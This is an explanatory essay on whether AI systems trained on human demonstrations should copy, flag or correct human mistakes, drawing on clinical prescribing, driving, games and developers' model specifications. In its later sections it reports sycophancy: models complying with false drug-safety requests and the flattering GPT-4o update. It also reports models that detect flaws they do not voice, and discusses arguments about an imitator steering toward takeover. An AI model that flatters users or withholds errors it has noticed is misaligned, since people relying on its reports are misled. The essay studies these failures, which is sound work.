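# Whether AI systems trained on human demonstrations should flag human mistakes or imitate them

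## What it means for a model trained on people to copy or flag a mistake

Many AI systems learn from records of human behaviour. Language models learn from text people wrote, some driving systems learn from how human drivers steer, and researchers have trained medical systems on clinicians' treatment decisions. These records contain mistakes as well as skill, and a system that learns to imitate them can reproduce both.

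This matters most when the system works beside a person who seems to be making a mistake. A programmer may have misread the problem that a coding assistant is helping to solve, or a doctor may be about to order the wrong drug on a computer that also gives advice. The system can imitate what people usually do in that situation, point out the problem and leave the decision to the person, or act on its estimate of what the person really wants. The best response depends a good deal on why the person made the choice, and a record of the choice often doesn't show the reason.

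### Learning from demonstrations

Training a model on human demonstrations is called imitation learning. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define it as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, whom they call the expert. A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, either one action or a probability for every possible action. The expert supplies demonstrations, records of what someone did in a situation, such as a camera image paired with the driver's turn of the wheel, or a child's symptoms and diagnosis paired with the doctor's prescription.

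The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, set out in four steps. Developers collect demonstrations, for example from the logs of a human operator. They choose a model with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network. They define a loss function, a number that grows with the gap between the actions the model predicts and the actions the expert took. Then they adjust the parameters until the loss over all the demonstrations is as small as they can make it. For a choice among a few actions, a common loss is

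loss = average over all demonstrations of −log π(a | s)

where s is the situation, a is the action the person took, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to that action. The loss is low when the model gave a high probability to what the person in fact did.

*Diagnosis and treatment of acute respiratory illness in children under five* (Kjærgaard, Anastasaki and colleagues, 2019) reports on observed consultations with young children who had a cough or difficulty breathing. In Vietnam, the clinicians diagnosed a viral infection of the upper airways in 160 children and gave antibiotics to 102 of them (64%), although antibiotics do not act on viruses. Suppose a developer trains a model on those 160 cases, with the diagnosis as its only input. If the model assigns probability p to an antibiotic being given, its average loss is −0.64 log p − 0.36 log(1 − p), which is smallest at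 p = 0.64. Training therefore moves the model to the clinicians' rate, and no term in the formula depends on whether a child needed the drug. If the developer then sets the system to always suggest the most likely action, it will suggest an antibiotic for all 160 children.

Imitation learning, including behaviour cloning, assumes that the expert's behaviour is optimal or at least good, as Gammelli and colleagues explain, so it does not need a reward function, the numerical score that other methods try to maximise. According to Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, the usual aim is to replicate the expert rather than do better, and experts who choose badly can pass their errors on to the model.

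Some methods try to fix this. One ranks the demonstrations by the reward they earned and trains only on the best. That requires someone to score the outcomes, which is difficult for coughs because most viral infections clear up without treatment. Most children who took a needless antibiotic would have recovered anyway, so their prescriptions would score well. Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, uses the expert's behaviour to infer what reward the expert was pursuing, then looks for a policy that maximises it. This method tries to learn what the expert wants, but behaviour alone does not reveal that.

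### How developers train current assistants

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are not pure imitators. Their training begins with imitation, and developers then add other methods on top.

The first stage is pretraining, in which a network processes a very large body of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the network as learning one skill, predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). People wrote much of that text, so the model learns to predict what people write, errors included. This stage produces a base model, which is not yet an assistant because it treats an instruction as text to complete. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a small open model. Given a question, a base model may well continue with more questions.

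In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good responses to instructions. This is also behaviour cloning, but these demonstrations were chosen for their quality, whereas a clinic's ordinary records are not.

Developers then turn to human ratings, in a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers from the model and mark the ones they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from thousands of these comparisons to predict human preferences, and the developers train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early assistant, in this order. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) shows that the training update has the same form as in imitation, except that each response is weighted by its reward. A response that many people would write but that raters dislike gets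 less reinforcement. Raters can still introduce human error. If they favour a soothing answer to a worried parent, the model learns to give soothing answers. The reward model can also score flattery and padding highly, which *What Broke & Why* describes as a known weakness.

In a further stage of training, a program checks whether the model's mathematical answer matches the known one or whether its software passes a set of tests, and the model is rewarded according to the result. The reward does not depend on resemblance to human work, so the model can learn solutions that none of its demonstrations contained, and it gets no reward for repeating a common human error. Few clinical decisions can be checked this way, since no program can establish on the day, for example, whether a coughing child needed an antibiotic.

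The developers' documents fit this outline. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card* describes training on public internet text, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, followed by post-training towards the behaviour the company wants. It also mentions crowd workers who choose between answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company's models learn, through reinforcement learning, to reason before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes. Findings about systems that only imitate therefore apply partly to these assistants, and experiments are needed to show how far.

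### Four reasons for the same prescription

Clinicians often prescribe antibiotics for coughs, but not always. In a study by Kjærgaard and colleagues across Greece, Kyrgyzstan, Vietnam and Uganda, clinicians prescribed them in 50.6% of 771 consultations, ranging from 32% in Greece to 67% in Vietnam. *Use of antibiotics in children younger than two years in eight countries* followed 2,134 children and found antibiotic use in 39.5% of upper respiratory illnesses and 60.5% of lower ones.

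Suppose a mother brings a three-year-old with a cough to a clinic at the high end of antibiotic prescribing, where records show an antibiotic for about two in three coughs. The doctor records the diagnosis as a viral infection and prescribes amoxicillin, a common antibiotic. At least four things could explain the prescription.

The doctor may have made a random error, such as clicking the wrong line of a menu or prescribing something at the end of a long shift that they would not have prescribed that morning. These errors vary from person to person and from day to day and have no common direction, so the same clinic will sometimes fail to give an antibiotic to a child who needs one.

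Or the doctor may wrongly believe that a wet cough means bacteria. Mistakes that go in the same direction each time because of a false belief or a flawed way of deciding are biases. Some evidence suggests this kind of mistake. The Indonesian study *Use of antibiotics for common illnesses among children aged under 5 years* notes that international guidance on childhood illness calls for amoxicillin when rapid breathing indicates pneumonia. But the Vietnamese clinicians whom Kjærgaard and colleagues observed counted the child's breathing rate in only a quarter of consultations, and the median consultation lasted three minutes. *Antibiotic prescribing practice in management of cough and/or diarrhoea in Moshi Municipality*, a study at two Tanzanian hospitals, lists diagnostic uncertainty and prescribers' lack of knowledge among the causes of misuse.

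The doctor may also know all this and order the drug to reassure the mother. That would be a preference, which is what a person cares about, as opposed to how well they pursue it. The observers in the four-country study recorded what clinicians did but not why, so reassurance is only a hypothesis for those cases. Even when researchers talk to clinicians, it can be hard to tell a preference from a bias. In *Recurrent lower respiratory illnesses among young children in rural Kyrgyzstan*, clinicians often prescribed antibiotics regardless of fever, and sometimes as a precaution before they sent a child for an X-ray. A doctor who does this may care a great deal about not missing a case of pneumonia, which is a preference, or may overestimate how likely pneumonia is, which is a bias.

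Finally, the doctor may have acted on private information that nobody entered in the record. The child might have a second illness that makes an infection more dangerous. *Guideline Adherence in Antibiotic Prescribing to Patients with Respiratory Diseases* (Hek, van Esch and colleagues, 2020) reports that Dutch guidelines advise restraint with antibiotics for respiratory infections but allow them in some such cases, and that most studies of whether doctors follow guidelines ignore this exception. Those studies will count some sound prescriptions as errors, as would any software that ignored the exception. The family might also live a day's journey away and be unable to return if the child gets worse. The Tanzanian researchers list lack of opportunity for follow-up among the causes of misuse, but a doctor could reasonably defend a prescription on that ground.

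The random error and the bias make the order suboptimal, meaning it serves the doctor's own aims worse than another available choice would, but the other two explanations do not. Prescribing for reassurance may be bad medicine and may harm the child or, through antibiotic resistance, other patients, but it does what the doctor intended. A guideline breach is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than it appears.

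*Use of antibiotics contrary to guidelines for children's lower respiratory tract infections* reports that in Finland, after the release of a treatment guideline, children with non-wheezing bronchitis still received antibiotics in 81% of cases at private clinics and 59% at public ones, compared with 11% in a paediatric emergency department. These rates alone do not show whether the private doctors held a mistaken belief, cared more about satisfying parents, or saw different children. Whichever is true, a model trained on their records would learn to prescribe antibiotics in most cases, while one trained on the emergency department's records would learn to prescribe them rarely.

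### Copying, flagging and correcting

Suppose the clinic's computer runs an AI system. If the system copies the clinic's doctors, it offers amoxicillin as soon as the diagnosis is entered, because they usually order it.

When a doctor orders antibiotics for a child with a viral infection, a model that flags mistakes displays a message that guidelines advise against antibiotics for viral infections. The doctor can cancel the order or override the flag by dismissing the message and proceeding. If the child also has a second illness that justifies the drug, the doctor's choice was sound and the message was a false flag.

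If the system corrects, it changes the order itself, for instance from amoxicillin to paracetamol and fluids, with or without telling the doctor. Flagging and correcting can be hard to tell apart in real software, as when it swaps the drug and offers an undo button. A workable test is to call it a flag if the child would still receive the drug the doctor ordered when the doctor does nothing further, and a correction if the child would receive the system's replacement.

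Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians warnings or advice while they treat patients. Researchers have tested its warnings on working professionals for decades, which is why so much of the evidence about flagging comes from medicine.

General-purpose assistants face the same choice in other work. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave, and two of its examples concern a programmer who asks for a bug fix. If Claude notices other bugs, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. If it disagrees with the way the programmer wants the fix done, it can voice its concerns but should still attempt the fix as requested. Both are instructions to flag, though the document acknowledges that training may fall short of what Anthropic intends.

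### What a model learns and what it says

A model trained to copy people does not always have to copy their mistakes in use. A behaviour-cloning system that can only output prescriptions has no way to flag a mistake, but a language model's training text can include both accounts of doctors who prescribed antibiotics for coughs and the guidelines and studies that criticise them. The model can therefore answer "amoxicillin" when asked what the doctor will probably order, and "no antibiotic" when asked what the guideline recommends. The later stages of training and the clinic's instructions to the system largely determine which answer it gives unprompted when the doctor places the order.

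Learning to predict a doctor's usual orders can also help a system flag mistakes. An order that is very unusual for that doctor and diagnosis is more likely to be a slip, and only a model that has learned the usual pattern can recognize it as unusual.

A model can also learn to flag mistakes by imitating people. Pharmacists query prescriptions and programmers comment on each other's code, and a model trained on records of those exchanges would learn to raise similar objections. But a model may correctly object to a doctor's order for amoxicillin and still include the drug when the clinic asks it to draft the treatment plan itself, so tests need to examine its comments and its own choices separately.

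## The case for copying people faithfully

Copying what people usually do has serious defenders, even though it can look like the least useful response to a mistake. Some of these defenders are thinking of AI systems far more capable than a prescribing tool.

### Safety

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, think a very advanced AI trained only to imitate people would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A system that seized control and then let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation because it would be easy to tell apart from any human. Training pushes the system towards behaviour that nobody can distinguish from a person's.

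Cohen and Hutter reply to six objections, including one they trace to a 2019 argument by Krueger. It holds that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so a learner that watches skilled people might settle on the simpler idea and pursue X by any means, including taking control of the world's resources to make sure of X. Cohen and Hutter answer that the learner has to explain all its data, and a model in which people act like people in most situations but optimally in a few is more complicated than one in which they always act like people. They add that careful human work, such as making ever smaller computer chips, looks nothing like taking over the world as a precaution, and that a learner clever enough to take over the world could tell the two apart.

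Another objection comes from a 2022 story by Branwen, who offers it as plausible rather than likely. In the story, a model trained on human text starts treating its own recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI. Such stories often end with the AI in control, so the model continues toward that ending. Cohen and Hutter reply that the model has little evidence for that reading unless someone sets it up on purpose. They add that even then, the model would be imitating a human author who can describe a takeover but does not know how to carry one out, so the text would not contain a plan that works.

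Their first premise is weaker than it looks. Nobody has ever been in a position to take total control, so history is little evidence that people would refuse to. An imitator might also have options that no person has had. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers train AI systems on the writing of almost everyone, give them software tools, and can run millions of copies that exchange information quickly.

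*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen and Hutter, 2022) gives a mathematical version of the argument for an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. Suppose two models of a doctor both fit the records so far, but one puts the chance that the doctor prescribes amoxicillin to a certain child at 60% and the other at 70%. The chance that the doctor withholds it is then 40% under the first model and 30% under the second. The imitator uses the lower figure for each action, so it prescribes amoxicillin with probability 60%, withholds it with probability 30%, and asks the doctor with the remaining 10%. The main theorem limits how likely an event can be with the imitator in charge if it would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. The requests for help also quickly become rare.

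This protects against disasters that people almost never cause, but not against mistakes they make every day. An imitator that gave antibiotics for viral infections as often as the Vietnamese clinicians did would still satisfy the theorem.

The argument also covers only part of how developers build current assistants. After the imitation stage, they train the model for reward but penalise it for moving too far from the original copy:

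score = reward − β × KL(assistant ‖ copy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(assistant's probability ÷ copy's probability) over the actions the assistant takes, and β sets how strict the penalty is. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty is unreliable when the copy is a Bayesian predictor, which weighs many possible models of the person. In a situation unlike any in its data, such a predictor is uncertain what the person would do and spreads its probability over many actions, including bad ones, so the penalty for a bad action is small. The proof concerns an idealised learner that no one could build. The paper's remedy is to use the cautious, question-asking imitator as the copy, but no one yet knows how to compute a good approximation of it.

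### Reasons nobody wrote down

People know a good deal that they cannot put into rules. Version 11 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, contained more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. In *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, Kothari (2023) reports Musk's account of the next version, which learned from video of human drivers and has no code for slowing down at speed bumps or leaving room for cyclists.

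The same could be true of habits that look like mistakes. Suppose the clinic's doctors give antibiotics more readily to children from distant villages, whose families cannot easily return. If the records include home addresses, a system trained to copy the doctors can learn this pattern even though nobody explained it. A system that enforced the guideline would eliminate the pattern.

The argument works only if the records contain some trace of the reason. Without the addresses, the copy learns only the clinic's average rate and can't direct the drug to the families who live far away. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raises a related worry, that demanding work may rely on intuition and planning that barely show in what people do. A copy also can't tell a habit with a good unwritten reason from one that survives because consultations last three minutes.

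### Working with a partner

A partner's mistake in a cooperative game hurts you, unlike an opponent's mistake in a competitive one, and it hurts most if you were counting on perfect play. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a small game in which an AI makes a choice that would earn the pair 8 points if its human partner then chose well. The partner chooses badly and they earn 1 point, the worst possible result.

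They tested the idea in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook, and earn 20 points for each soup they serve. For each of five kitchen layouts, the researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people, split the data in half, and used behaviour cloning to build a model of a human player from each half. They used one model for training and the other in place of a human in tests.

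Agents trained by playing with copies of themselves, or with a group of other AI agents, scored very well with each other but far worse with the simulated human. The behaviour-cloning model, which simply copied human play, generally did better with the simulated human than these agents did. The best results came from an agent trained alongside the human model, using reinforcement learning to maximise their shared score.

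The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one agent for all five layouts. The agent that had practised with the human model beat the other two types in three layouts and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over both was statistically significant. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it could lead or follow, while the agents without human data usually relied on everyone moving in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

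This is good evidence for taking account of how people really behave, including their mistakes, but weaker evidence for copying them. The winning agent used a model of human play to predict its partner, then chose its own moves to raise the score. The test with real people did not include the agent that simply copied human play.

Later work also casts some doubt on the need for human data. Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that their agent won simply because it had practised in a wider variety of situations. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent that had practised with AI partners following many different conventions played the ring-shaped kitchen with 25 people. Its average score exceeded the 3.25 that players reached with an expert human partner, though with so few people the margin was only just significant. *CooT* (2025) goes further in the direction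 Carroll and colleagues recommended, with an agent that adapts to a new partner from the play it has just seen. Such an agent can learn what a particular person expects without having copied people in general.

Chess gives a more exact measure of how closely a model can copy people. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict the next move a human will make. Each network learned from 12 million online games between players of similar strength, at rating levels ranging across the set from 1100, well below the site's average, to 1900, well above it. The researchers tested each network on about 500,000 positions from every rating level.

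Maia matched the human move 46% to 52% of the time. Stockfish, a leading conventional chess engine, did so 33% to 41% of the time, and the best version of Leela, which learned by playing against itself, reached 46%. Limiting how far Stockfish looked ahead weakened it but did not make it play like a weaker human. Its strongest versions were the best at predicting even fairly weak players, but each Maia network was most accurate for players near the level it had trained on. Maia also predicted people's serious errors better than Leela did.

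*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with a single model that accounts for both players' ratings and predicts human moves more accurately. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) reports a 25% improvement in prediction over Maia. Copying people closely can also reproduce their biases. When *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) paired Maia with Leela as a team, most of the human biases the researchers looked for appeared in Maia's suggestions. A partner that plays like a person is easier to anticipate, but these studies measure prediction and do not show that a player would win more games with Maia's advice than with Leela's.

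### Restraint

A system that flags or corrects people's choices needs a standard for what they should have done, and that standard may be wrong. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from the cooking game *Overcooked*. A player who dislikes onions picks up only tomatoes, although onion soup would score better. An AI partner trained with high-scoring players adds onions to the pot anyway, and the mixed soup scores nothing. Judged by score, the player's choice is a mistake, but the score doesn't account for their dislike of onions.

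A copy imposes no such standard, and respect for the person's autonomy is part of its appeal. But the system has to copy the right person. A model of players who mostly make onion soup would fetch onions too. In the clinic, if most of the doctors order amoxicillin, a system that copies them will suggest it even to a colleague who rarely prescribes antibiotics.

### What happens when the copy is imperfect

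In *Against mimicry*, on the site Arbital, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. He ultimately rejects the idea, but he thinks it is more sensible than it first appears, because a perfect copycat never does anything the user wouldn't do, which rules out most catastrophes in a way that is easy to understand.

People may be too poor at a task to give good demonstrations. A person steering a robot by remote control, for example, would struggle with movements that ordinary control software makes easily. Christiano suggests imitating a human assisted by an AI. One AI handles the basic motions, the human decides how to combine them, and a second AI learns from what they achieve together.

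This fixes the lack of skill and could also fix some errors of judgement. If software had warned the clinic's doctors against prescribing antibiotics for viral infections, and they had heeded it, their records would contain fewer needless prescriptions, and an AI trained to copy them would make fewer too. A helper that only speeds up typing would leave the doctors' false beliefs in the data.

Christiano's main objection is that a machine usually cannot copy a person exactly, and its closest copy may be terrible. Suppose a person stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but can knock the pile over just as a person does.

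By three measures of imitation, the robot copies the person best when it knocks the pile over every time. The person never stacks the blocks slowly, so a slow success counts as a failure of imitation. If the robot knocks the pile over with probability q, the chance that it does the same as the person on a given trial is 0.05 × q, which is highest when q is 1. The KL divergence from the person's behaviour is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, and log(1 ÷ 0.05), or about 3, if it always fails. The behaviour-cloning loss has the same flaw. The robot cannot reproduce the fast successes in 95% of the demonstrations, so it can reduce only the −0.05 log q part of the loss, which is smallest when q is 1.

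The user wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which no demonstration shows. In the Arbital essay, Christiano concludes that developers cannot promise that a copy won't do anything its user wouldn't do, and should not want to make that promise. As a fallback, he would have the system maximise something, such as a rater's score or an estimate of what the person is trying to achieve.

His proposal to copy a human with an AI's help would work for this robot, since a person directing the slow arm would demonstrate how to succeed at the arm's speed. It would not help if the machine's perception or judgement were worse than the person's, because the machine still could not match the person's choices.

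### Rolling through stop signs

All of these arguments apply to driving, because human drivers often slow down at a stop sign without stopping. Most US states require a full stop, according to The Drive.

In October 2020 Tesla gave some FSD cars a "rolling stop" function. According to the recall report Tesla filed with the US road safety regulator (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037*, 2022), the car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if the owner had enabled the function, no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists were nearby, visibility was good, and every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the function. Tesla knew of no collisions, and Musk said "there were no safety issues" (Claims Journal, 2022).

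Engineers designed this function, so the car did not learn it by imitation. The conditions seem meant to describe what a careful driver does without thinking. A San Francisco resident interviewed for The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) says much the same of her own rolling stops: "I only do it if it's safe." She doubts that driverless cars can judge the risk as well. Christiano's problem applies here too. A car that rolls through stops like a person but detects cyclists less reliably than a person does is more dangerous than a car that always stops, even though always stopping is a poorer imitation of human driving.

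Version 12, which learned from human driving, is a more direct test. Kothari reports that during Musk's live demonstration in August 2023, the car slowed at a stop sign and crossed the painted line without halting. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that only 0.5% of people stop. Notebookcheck understood the figure as the share of drivers who stop completely at every stop sign, which is a less surprising claim. Either way, a faithful copy of Tesla's data would usually break the law. Musk said the company had specially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted.

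Tesla once described its aim as copying drivers in general, but it now writes in *Article 39*, a safety case for European regulators, that its network learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Somebody has to decide which driving counts as high quality, and that choice of data builds a view about how people should drive into the system.

In the same document, Tesla makes the coordination argument for speeding, asking for permission to exceed the speed limit in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic. It examined 708 samples of European driving in which the system had exceeded the limit it detected, and reports that in 98% of the high-speed cases the car was no faster than the median vehicle around it. But five former employees told Reuters (2026) that the clips they reviewed of the system in the United States regularly showed speeding, and that engineers and others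 higher up treated it as a low priority. One recalled a car doing 60 miles per hour in a 25 zone, which is hard to justify as keeping up with traffic.

In October 2026 NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the posted limit in active school zones. The agency's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists no crashes, and NHTSA has not decided whether to grant the petition. Matching the speed of traffic may suit the drivers behind, but a child crossing the road needs the car to keep to the limit even if other drivers don't.

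## The case for flagging a mistake and leaving the decision to the person

A car that detects its driver speeding past a school can sound a warning and leave the speed to the driver. The driver may have missed the sign or be rushing a passenger to hospital, and the car cannot detect which. People who favour flagging want AI systems to handle most apparent mistakes the same way, by pointing them out and letting the person decide what to do.

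One reason to flag mistakes is that an AI system that only imitates people leaves some of its knowledge unused. A language model in a clinic may have learned the guideline on antibiotics, but that doesn't help a child if the model only suggests what the doctors usually order. If the model flags the mistake, the doctor sees the guideline while there is still time to change the order. The doctor also has information the model lacks, such as that the family lives a day's journey away, and can weigh it against the guideline without having to explain it to a computer.

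Flagging also keeps responsibility with the person who examined the child and answers to the family. If the software replaced the amoxicillin with paracetamol and the child turned out to have pneumonia, a developer who never saw the child would have made that choice. This argument is weaker when the person has no real chance to decide. A doctor with three minutes for each consultation may accept whatever is on the screen and still be blamed for the result.

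Finally, the person can ignore a flag that is wrong. Suppose the system objects to ten correct prescriptions. If the doctor gives in twice, two children go without a drug they needed, whereas a system that changed the orders itself could have withheld it from all ten. But this protects patients only if the doctor can tell good flags from bad ones. A doctor who dismisses eight flags in ten without reading them will reject just as many of the false ones, but will also miss most of the correct ones.

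### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, mostly favours flagging. OpenAI issued the current version on 29 October 2026, introduced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and organised it around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

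Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI rejects two kinds of model. One follows instructions only literally, or aims for immediate approval, and so fails in cases its users did not foresee. The other privately decides what a person "really" wants and substitutes its own judgement for theirs. OpenAI wants the model to consider how the person might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or more time to think.

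Its example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. It may flag the email but may not hold it back or soften it without asking. Mowshowitz says more bluntly that the AI should warn people when they are being idiots, but let them be idiots.

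Under the version of OpenAI's Model Spec published on 27 October 2025, a model must by default not mislead anyone. By OpenAI's definition, a model lies if it makes a statement it knows to be untrue or deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. A model that notices a serious error in a user's business plan and polishes the prose without mentioning the error therefore breaks this rule. OpenAI also asks the model to be a "firm sounding board" that is willing to disagree with the user.

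The OpenAI *Model Spec* of February 2025 introduced a rule against sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. A model may ask why a user holds a view, or sympathise with it, but should not change its answer to a factual question in order to agree. It should criticise users' work when they ask it to. Under another rule in that version, if a conversation seems to be heading away from the user's own long-term goals, the model should briefly point this out and then respect the user's decision.

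The Model Spec gives each of its rules a level of authority. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the February 2025 rule against sycophancy at user level and the rule on pointing out possible problems as a guideline. A user or developer can switch off a user-level rule only by explicit instruction, but the model may drop a guideline if it infers from the context that they don't want it. A programmer who keeps asking only for code might therefore stop getting warnings without having decided to give them up.

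In the October 2025 version, OpenAI also forbids the model ever to steer the user towards a goal of its own, whether by manipulation, hiding relevant facts, emphasising some views over others, or refusing to discuss a subject. In one example, a user who is no longer sure they like their partner asks whether to break up. OpenAI approves a reply in which the model tells the user that only they can decide and asks when their feelings began to change. It rejects a reply in which the model says yes on the grounds that asking the question shows the relationship is over.

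This rule is in some tension with the others. OpenAI wants the model to support users' thinking "without attempting to influence or constrain their conclusions", but the purpose of a flag is to influence a conclusion. The rules are compatible if the model gives only facts and reasons the user would want, and stops once the user has understood them. OpenAI also lists hiding a relevant fact as a way to steer someone, so staying silent doesn't avoid the problem.

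The break-up example is also easy because the model knows almost nothing about the relationship. It would be harder if the user had spent weeks describing a partner who reads their messages and controls their money. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the examples added in October 2026 have answers so obvious that they teach little about difficult cases.

OpenAI's Model Spec, in its February 2025 version, more clearly limits what a model may do on its own initiative. A model helping someone through a conflict with a colleague can suggest ways to approach the colleague, but must never message the colleague unprompted. Similarly, Anthropic says Claude should mention bugs beyond the one it was asked to fix, but not necessarily fix them.

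OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a further change in August 2026, which clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for flagging because many mistakes reach an assistant inside a question. A parent who asks which antibiotic works fastest on a cold has assumed that at least one works. All of these rules describe what OpenAI intends. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that the company acknowledges in the current version that its models "do not yet fully reflect" them.

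### What models can now tell a doctor

Flagging is useful mainly when models perform at least as well as the people they advise. On some medical tasks, they now perform much better than doctors. MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system, makes language models work like a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests and challenge one another.

King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of the published *New England Journal of Medicine* cases in an early test, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the test used 304 interactive cases and 21 American and British doctors. The doctors had to work without textbooks or colleagues, so the comparison was less like ordinary practice.

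Microsoft published a stronger study in the journal *Science* on 22 October 2026 and summarised it in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. This time the physicians had reference materials. On very hard cases from the same medical journal, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

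The emergency figures matter more for everyday flagging, since few patients resemble the puzzling cases that medical journals publish. They imply that in at least 33 cases out of 100, on average, the AI had the right diagnosis when the physician did not. If the physicians were sometimes right when the AI was wrong, that number must be higher for the AI to reach 80% overall.

The AI still got a fifth of the emergency cases wrong, and the physicians may have got some of those right. This is the statistical case for having the AI flag a doctor's diagnosis rather than replace it, because a doctor who keeps the decision can keep those correct diagnoses. But the study tested the AI and the physicians separately on simulated patients, so it doesn't show what the physicians would have done if the AI had told them they were wrong.

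### Flaws a model detects but doesn't mention

A model can have relevant knowledge that does not appear in its output. Saunders and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, with models far weaker than today's. They used behaviour cloning to train language models to write critiques. On a summarisation task, the critiques helped human evaluators find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

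The researchers then compared what the models could detect with what they put into words. A model would write several answers to the same task, and the researchers would choose the best in two ways. In the first, a version of the model trained to detect flaws scored each answer, and they took the one it rated as least likely to have any. In the second, the model wrote critiques of the answers, people checked whether the critiques were valid, and the researchers took the answer with the least severe criticism. The measure is

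gap = quality of the answer chosen by detection − quality of the answer chosen by critique

A positive gap suggests that the model detected flaws it did not describe. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge they cannot or do not express as critiques.

The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the measure. On three simple tasks, including addition and alphabetizing words, the gap was negative. A human checked the critiques, while the detector worked alone and made errors. This makes the critiques look better than they would if the model had to judge their validity itself, so the method tends to underestimate how much a model leaves unsaid. The researchers also tried replacing the human check with a model's own prediction of how helpful each critique would be.

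The gap between detecting a mistake and explaining it is partly due to skill, and training can reduce it. OpenAI later trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in code. Current models also reason at length before they answer, which gives them more opportunity to turn a vague sign of trouble into a specific objection. The 2022 results show that detecting and explaining are separate abilities, but they don't show how large the gap is now.

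### Telling people what they want to hear

A model may also go along with a mistake it is able to explain. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested this with pairs of names for the same drug. After checking that the models knew which names matched, they made requests such as asking for a note telling people to take acetaminophen because Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen, had new side effects. The GPT models they tested complied every time. The most resistant model, a version of Meta's Llama, still complied in 42% of cases.

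When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, the best of the GPT models refused and gave the right reason in 94% of cases. These models therefore already had the knowledge to flag the mistake, and needed only a few extra words in the instructions to use it. The study tested models that developers have since replaced, but it distinguishes ignorance from compliance more clearly than most.

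Training on human ratings helps explain why this happens, since reward models can score flattery highly. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of how well models follow their developers' published rules, cites the update as a case where a model fell short of OpenAI's Model Spec.

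OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The model did well on the usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and it released the update.

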